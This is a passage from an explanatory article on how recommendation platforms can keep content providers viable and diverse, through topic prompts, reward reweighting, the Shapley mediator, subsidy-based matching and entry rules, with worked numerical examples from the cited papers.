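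Moving several providers at once is harder. Suppose two providers would each do better on the other's topic. If they move one at a time, both must spend at least one period on the same topic, and the other topic's readers are worse off. Prasad and colleagues therefore plan all the prompts together, using mixed-integer programming, a method for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no decisions. They compared the results with the best policy that adapts its recommendations but sends no prompts. In synthetic tests with five providers and 50 users, prompting raised average user benefit over time by 5.8% with 10 types of content and by 10.7% with 20. With film preferences from the MovieLens dataset, ten providers and 100 users, the gains were 3.3% and 3.5%. The gains varied widely between synthetic tests, and all the providers were simulated. With 50 types of content, the solver had found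 no workable plan after 12 hours.

Providers may also refuse for strategic reasons. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, describes two creators who share an audience. Both would gain if one of them made something slightly different, but the first one asked may refuse, hoping the platform will ask the other and spare it the cost and risk. Similarly, provider 1 in the three-topic example earns 0.06 in the equilibrium that is better for readers and 0.10 in the other, so it has a reason to ignore the suggestion and stay on topic 2 until provider 2 gives up. Boutilier and colleagues also warn that a platform that doesn't coordinate its advice may send many creators after the same gap in the market.

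### Changing the rewards or the ranking

When the only equilibrium is bad, the platform has to change what providers earn. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving more weight to users whom current content serves badly. The platform can pay providers more for reaching these users, or choose these users' recommendations from a larger pool of providers so that more providers discover the audience. It recalculates the weights periodically, and a group's weight falls as its members become more satisfied.

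In their illustration, five providers serve five users, one of whom has tastes midway between those of the other four. Two providers make content close to the central user's tastes, and nobody makes content specifically for two of the outer users. Halving the reward for the central user spreads the providers out. Yao and colleagues also tested the larger-pool method for three weeks on a leading short-video platform and found statistically significant improvements in user engagement and content diversity. The test is better evidence than a simulation would be that a platform can steer its providers, though it didn't involve suggesting topics. Yao and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.2 between how much of a topic the platform shows and how much of it providers make, but this is weak, and the causation could run in either direction.

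Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, change the ranking rule itself. Their rule, the *Shapley mediator*, is named after the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint gain according to each participant's contribution. For each reader, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose quality for that reader is at least that number. If no item qualifies, it shows nothing. A slightly worse item gets nearly as much exposure as the best one, so a provider gains little from narrowly beating a rival. If providers change their content one at a time, each to gain exposure, they eventually reach a point where none can gain more by changing alone.

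The blank screens are necessary for the guarantee. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that a rule that always shows something cannot both guarantee an equilibrium and meet their fairness conditions, which include showing equally good items equally often and the best item most often.

Some readers are worse off as a result. In the paper's example, provider 1 chooses between two items and provider 2 has only one. If the platform always shows the best match, provider 1 picks the item that narrowly wins two of the three readers, and the readers' benefits are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under the Shapley mediator, provider 1 picks the item that suits the third reader, and the benefits become 0.77, 0.605 and 0.77. The total rises from 2 to 2.145, but two of the three readers are worse off. Under either rule, readers' losses compared with the best possible outcome can be arbitrarily large.

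The same trade-off appears in the two-provider example with the conversion rate of 0.3, where suggestions could achieve nothing. If the platform uses the Shapley mediator, (2,2) is no longer an equilibrium. The two equilibria are (1,2), with welfare of 0.64, and (2,1), with welfare of 0.31, assuming a blank screen is worth nothing to a reader. Both values are well above 0.13, but readers of topic 2 see a blank screen two-thirds of the time, even though there is a blog for them to read.

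## Keeping providers from leaving

In the game described so far, a provider with too few readers can only switch topics. Two other papers that Ben-Porat co-wrote use a different model, in which each provider keeps its topic but leaves the platform if its exposure or engagement in any period falls below its *viability threshold*. Providers make no other decisions, and those that leave never return. The platform therefore has to plan which providers to keep and which readers to send them.

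*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) presented the first of these models at the machine-learning conference ICML. Ben-Porat did part of his work on it as an intern at Google Research. The paper criticizes the *myopic policy*, which always shows each reader the best match now and ignores which providers may leave later.

### Six readers and three providers

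In the paper's main example, three providers stand on a line, two units apart, and each needs two readers per period. A reader's benefit from a provider is 2 minus the distance between them. Readers 1 and 2 stand exactly where provider 1 is, reader 4 where provider 2 is, and reader 6 where provider 3 is. Reader 3 is almost halfway between providers 1 and 2 but slightly closer to provider 1. Reader 5 is almost halfway between providers 2 and 3 but slightly closer to provider 2. With ε as a small number, the readers' benefits are:

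| Reader | Myopic, first period | Myopic, later periods | With subsidies, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | 1 − ε |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 + ε | 1 + ε | 1 − ε |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 + 2ε | 8 + 2ε | 10 − 2ε |

The myopic policy sends provider 3 only one reader, so provider 3 leaves. Reader 6 is then left with provider 2, which is worth nothing to that reader.

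The platform can prevent this with a *subsidy*, which means showing a reader a slightly worse match so that the provider of that match stays. It sends reader 5 to provider 3. Provider 2 is now one reader short, so the platform also sends it reader 3, whom provider 1 can spare. Readers 3 and 5 each lose 2ε per period, and reader 6 keeps a benefit of 2. If ε is below 1/4, this benefit exceeds the total losses by the end of the second period.

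Sending reader 3 directly to provider 3 would also keep every provider, and only one reader would be worse off. But that reader would get nothing, and the total would fall to 9 + ε, which is less than the total when two readers each give up a little.

### The matching problem

To find the best subsidies in general, Mladenov and colleagues set up a constrained matching problem. Let n(q) be the number of requests of type q in a period, r(q,c) the benefit of answering such a request with provider c, and ν(c) the provider's viability threshold. The platform chooses π(q,c), the share of type-q requests that it sends to provider c, and y(c), which is 1 if it keeps the provider and 0 if it does not. In the simplest version, where a reader's benefits just add up, it maximises

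the sum over all q and c of n(q) × π(q,c) × r(q,c)

under three conditions:

- The shares π(q,c) for each type of request add up to 1, so every request gets an answer.
- π(q,c) ≤ y(c), so requests go only to providers that the platform keeps.
- For each provider, the sum over q of n(q) × π(q,c) is at least ν(c) × y(c), so every provider it keeps reaches its threshold.

This sum includes only readers' benefits, so the platform keeps a provider if readers are better off with it and otherwise lets it go. Repeating the solution every period gives the highest possible average welfare in the long run, because any other policy also ends up with some fixed set of providers and cannot do better with that set than the solution does. The argument assumes that each type of request arrives exactly as often as expected.

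The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Mladenov and colleagues infer the hardness from the special case in which all thresholds are zero, but that case is easy because the platform can keep every provider. Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, later proved the hardness starting from exact cover, a standard hard problem of picking sets that together contain every element exactly once.

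An approximate solution is easier to find. Once the platform has fixed the set of providers to keep, matching readers to them is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Mladenov and colleagues prove that the value of an extra provider never grows as the set gets larger, a property called submodularity. An algorithm can therefore build the set step by step and achieve at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. It cannot simply keep adding providers, because the platform has to divert readers to each one, which can leave readers worse off.

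For their experiments, they used a faster method without this guarantee. They let y(c) take any value between 0 and 1, solved the resulting linear program and rounded the answer. In preliminary tests, this did at least as well as adding providers one by one.

### Simulations

The main experiment used 50 simulated providers and about 4,500 readers. Each reader got one recommendation per period, and each provider needed 80 readers, so there were just enough readers to keep everybody. In the "uniform" version, readers were spread evenly over topics. In the "skewed" version, some topics were popular and others had fewer but more loyal readers. The researchers measured benefit as minus the distance between reader and provider, which makes zero the maximum. The averages over five runs of ten periods were:

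| | Myopic | With subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: average welfare | −2.41 | −1.23 |
| Uniform: viable providers | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Skewed: average welfare | −5.68 | −3.40 |
| Skewed: viable providers | 34.4 | 42.0 |

Two further simulations took readers' tastes from real data. One used MovieLens film ratings, with 250 films as the providers and 1,000 readers. The other used a 2010 dataset of who followed whom on Twitter, with 300 popular accounts and 566 readers. In both, subsidies kept more providers and gave readers a higher average benefit. However, each provider needed ten readers to stay, so at most 100 films and 56 accounts could survive under any policy, and the platform mainly had to choose which providers to lose. The researchers simulated the departures and chose the ten-reader threshold themselves.

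They also tried recommending providers at random, with better matches more likely to be chosen. On synthetic data, this did worse than the myopic policy. Spreading exposure does not help unless it lifts particular providers over their thresholds.

### Who loses

Subsidies raised average welfare partly at the expense of readers who were already very well served. In another example from the paper, with 12 readers and two providers, keeping the second provider raises total welfare by only ε but leaves one reader 8ε short of their best possible result. To discourage such outcomes, a platform can modify the matching problem to penalize the largest individual loss.

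How much the worst-off reader loses depends on how readers value additional recommendations. Mladenov and colleagues tested this with 50 providers and about 900 readers, who each saw four recommendations per period. They compared each reader's benefit with what a policy designed for that reader alone would give. When all four recommendations counted equally, the largest shortfall was 37.9 with subsidies and 36.6 under the myopic policy, although average welfare was higher with subsidies (63.6 against 48.6). When each recommendation was worth a tenth as much as the one before, the largest shortfall was smaller with subsidies (7.2 against 10.2). In that case, the platform could use the later recommendations, which readers hardly valued, to support providers.

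### When the platform has to learn

Mladenov and colleagues assume that the platform knows what every reader likes. Ben-Porat and Torkan drop this assumption. In their model, presented at The Web Conference in 2023, one reader arrives per round, and the platform shows them one provider's content and learns from their reaction. At the end of each period, any provider below its threshold leaves.

Three examples show when a subsidy is worthwhile. Each has two providers, two types of reader and periods of 100 rounds. Provider 1 is worth 1 to type-1 readers and nothing to type-2 readers, and the reverse is true of provider 2.

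In the first example, both types are equally common and each provider needs 40 readers per period. The myopic policy sends each about 50, but in about 3.5% of periods, fewer than 40 readers of one type turn up, and their provider leaves for good. If a period is a month, this happens after a little over two years on average. From then on, half of all readers get nothing. A platform can avoid this by subsidizing a provider in the rare months when it would otherwise fall short.

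In the second example, provider 1 needs only 10 readers but provider 2 needs 60. Provider 2 is short of readers in nearly every period, so the platform has to subsidize it permanently. Each period, the platform sends it about ten type-1 readers, who get no benefit. The average benefit is 0.9 per round with the subsidy and about 0.5 without it.

The third example has the same thresholds, but 90% of readers are type 1. To keep provider 2, the platform would have to send it about 50 readers per period who do not want its content, and the average benefit would be 0.5. If the platform lets provider 2 leave, the average is 0.9. With these thresholds, keeping provider 2 raises the average benefit only if more than 30% of readers want its content.

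Theorem 1 of the paper shows more generally that never subsidising providers and always keeping all of them both lead, in some cases, to *regret* that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Regret is the total benefit lost compared with the best policy of a platform that knew readers' tastes and how common each type was. In the proof's simplest case, all readers like provider 1 and nobody likes provider 2, which needs 20 readers out of every 100 to stay. Keeping provider 2 therefore wastes a fifth of all recommendations for as long as the platform runs.

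Ben-Porat and Torkan's own algorithm works in three steps:

1. For a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), it keeps every provider above its threshold and records how readers react.
2. It uses these records to choose which providers to keep.
3. In the remaining periods it shows only those providers, and subsidises any that would otherwise fall short.

The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if periods are not too long. The average loss per round therefore shrinks as T grows. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. The authors prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order. Their proof uses two providers, one very slightly better than the other, who serve the same group of readers, which is only large enough to support one of them. Keeping both while finding out which is better requires showing their content to readers it doesn't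 suit, and dropping the wrong one causes a small permanent loss.

The guarantee depends on two demanding conditions. The platform must be able to keep every provider during the first step. If the thresholds add up to much more than the available recommendations, as in the MovieLens simulation, regret can again grow in proportion to T. The platform must also know every threshold in advance. The paper proves that otherwise no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to T. A platform could find a threshold by cutting the provider's exposure until it left, but the knowledge would then be useless. The authors concede that platforms rarely know the thresholds and suggest asking providers, who would have a reason to overstate them.

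The algorithm is also impractical with many providers, because it compares every possible set of them, and 100 providers form about 10^30 sets. A faster version exists, but its guarantee is measured against only 63% of the best possible result.

### Do providers have a threshold?

The general idea that providers need exposure is well founded. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite a projection by the research firm EMARKETER that US creators will get 59% of their social media revenue from sponsored content in 2026, and only 24.4% from platform payouts. Sponsors pay for an audience, but money is not the only reason creators want one. Chen and colleagues also cite Srinivasan's work on Reddit, where anonymous creators respond strongly to attention even though they have little chance of earning money or a reputation from it.

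This evidence supports a link between exposure and output, but not a fixed level of exposure below which a provider quits. A provider might instead post less often or put in less effort. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* that Qian and Xie observed something like this on the streaming platform Twitch. When a star left, both the production and the viewing of similar content fell, and smaller creators of such content reduced their effort. The model of Mladenov and colleagues would imply the opposite, because its readers never leave and a star's audience has to go to the remaining providers.

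A less rigid assumption is that providers with low exposure are likely, but not certain, to leave. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example with two groups of 100 readers and one group of 10. Provider 1 is worth 0.9 to each reader in the large groups and 0.2 to each in the small one. Provider 2 is worth 0.1 to each reader in the first large group, 0.4 to each in the second and 0.9 to each in the small one. Almost nobody wants provider 3. A provider with a tenth of all exposure has an even chance of staying, and the chance rises steeply with exposure.

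Whether subsidizing provider 2 raises readers' total benefit depends on how sharp the threshold is. If provider 2 leaves, the total is 182 per period. If exactly a tenth of all exposure were enough to keep it, the platform would have to send it 11 readers from the second large group, and the total would be 183.5. Under the softer rule, those 11 readers give only an even chance that it stays. Sending four more raises the chance to 87%, but the total drops to 181.5 even if provider 2 stays. A platform might still choose the subsidy for the sake of the small group, which gains a great deal, but not to raise the total.

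De Pasquale and colleagues also compare two simple rules for protecting providers. The first guarantees every provider the same minimum exposure, so the platform must promote provider 3 as well. In the example, a minimum of one tenth reduces readers' immediate benefit by about 13%, mostly because of provider 3. The second rule sets each provider's minimum according to how much readers want its content. It can bring provider 2 to the same exposure while reducing readers' immediate benefit by about 3%. The first rule may still be useful if provider 3 is the only one to offer a particular political viewpoint.

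### When readers leave too

In Huttenlocher and colleagues' model, readers leave if any recommendation suits them too poorly, and providers leave if their audience is too small. One of their examples has six readers and two providers, and each provider needs at least three readers to stay. Two readers like only provider 1, three like only provider 2, and the sixth likes both but prefers provider 2. The myopic policy gives the sixth reader to provider 2, for a total benefit of about 5.87. Provider 1 then leaves, its two readers leave because they don't like provider 2, and the total benefit drops to about 3.87 and stays there. If the platform had sent the sixth reader to provider 1, both providers would have stayed and the total would have been 5.5 in every period.

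One departure can also lead to others. In another example, providers and readers are spaced along a curve. Under the myopic policy, a provider leaves, then a reader, then another provider, until only two of each remain. The platform could have kept everyone, however many there were, by pairing neighbours.

When only providers can leave, a planning algorithm can guarantee 1/e of the best result, but guaranteeing *any* fixed fraction is NP-hard when readers can leave too. The proof turns a network into a platform by making each point a provider and each link a reader who likes only the two providers at its ends. Every provider needs all its readers, so two linked providers cannot both survive. Finding the best set of survivors then means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is known to be hard even to approximate.

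The paper's most dramatic results depend on a questionable assumption about when readers leave. With ten providers, seven recommendations per reader and randomly placed tastes, the myopic policy achieves on average less than 1% of the possible long-run engagement as the number of readers grows. In the model, readers leave if they get fewer than seven recommendations, so the platform loses everyone once four providers have gone. Real readers are unlikely to leave a site because it has six suitable creators instead of seven. The spread of departures along the curve does not depend on this assumption and is more convincing.

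As a practical remedy, Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest starting with the providers who have the fewest potential readers and giving them as many of those readers as possible. This worked well in simulations, especially where the myopic policy did badly.

### Effort and new arrivals

Providers in these models cannot work harder, and in the models' basic form new providers cannot join. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a provider with a larger audience puts more work into its content, which attracts more viewers. The platform earns money from advertising and may show people content that is not worth their time, because the exposure encourages the provider to improve.

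Providers in their model have no viability threshold, but the platform's best policy still creates a cut-off, which they call an "attention cliff". Providers below a certain ability get no exposure, while those just above it get a substantial amount. Small subjects are affected most, because only very able providers can attract enough viewers there to be worth the platform's support. The platform also values viewers' benefit only to the extent that it can earn advertising revenue from it, so it may drop a subject that viewers would want it to keep. Mladenov and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that the platform maximises readers' welfare.

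Chen and colleagues find that, under a mild condition, a platform that can also pay providers should use exposure alone for the less able ones and add money for the most able. As advertising becomes more profitable, the platform should rely more on payments and less on showing people content they do not want.

New providers must decide how much work to do before anyone has seen the result. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes guaranteeing them a number of showings, as early as possible, and giving a one-time bonus to those who pass a published test. The test should be neither too easy nor too hard. Suppose a newcomer gets ten showings and can raise the chance of pleasing each viewer from 50% to 60%. If passing requires pleasing five viewers, the improvement raises the chance of passing from 62% to 83%. If it requires pleasing nine,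 the chance rises only from 1% to 5%, so the extra work is hardly worthwhile.

A platform may also have too many providers. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, point out that if providers share a fixed total reward and new ones keep joining, each can spend less and less, and average quality falls towards zero. They propose charging an entry fee to discourage low-quality providers and adding the proceeds to the others' rewards, and they prove that this can raise quality. But their model measures all content on a single scale of quality, so it leaves out readers with unusual tastes, who could lose their only provider. In the six-reader example, a fee that drove out provider 3 would leave reader 6 with nothing.
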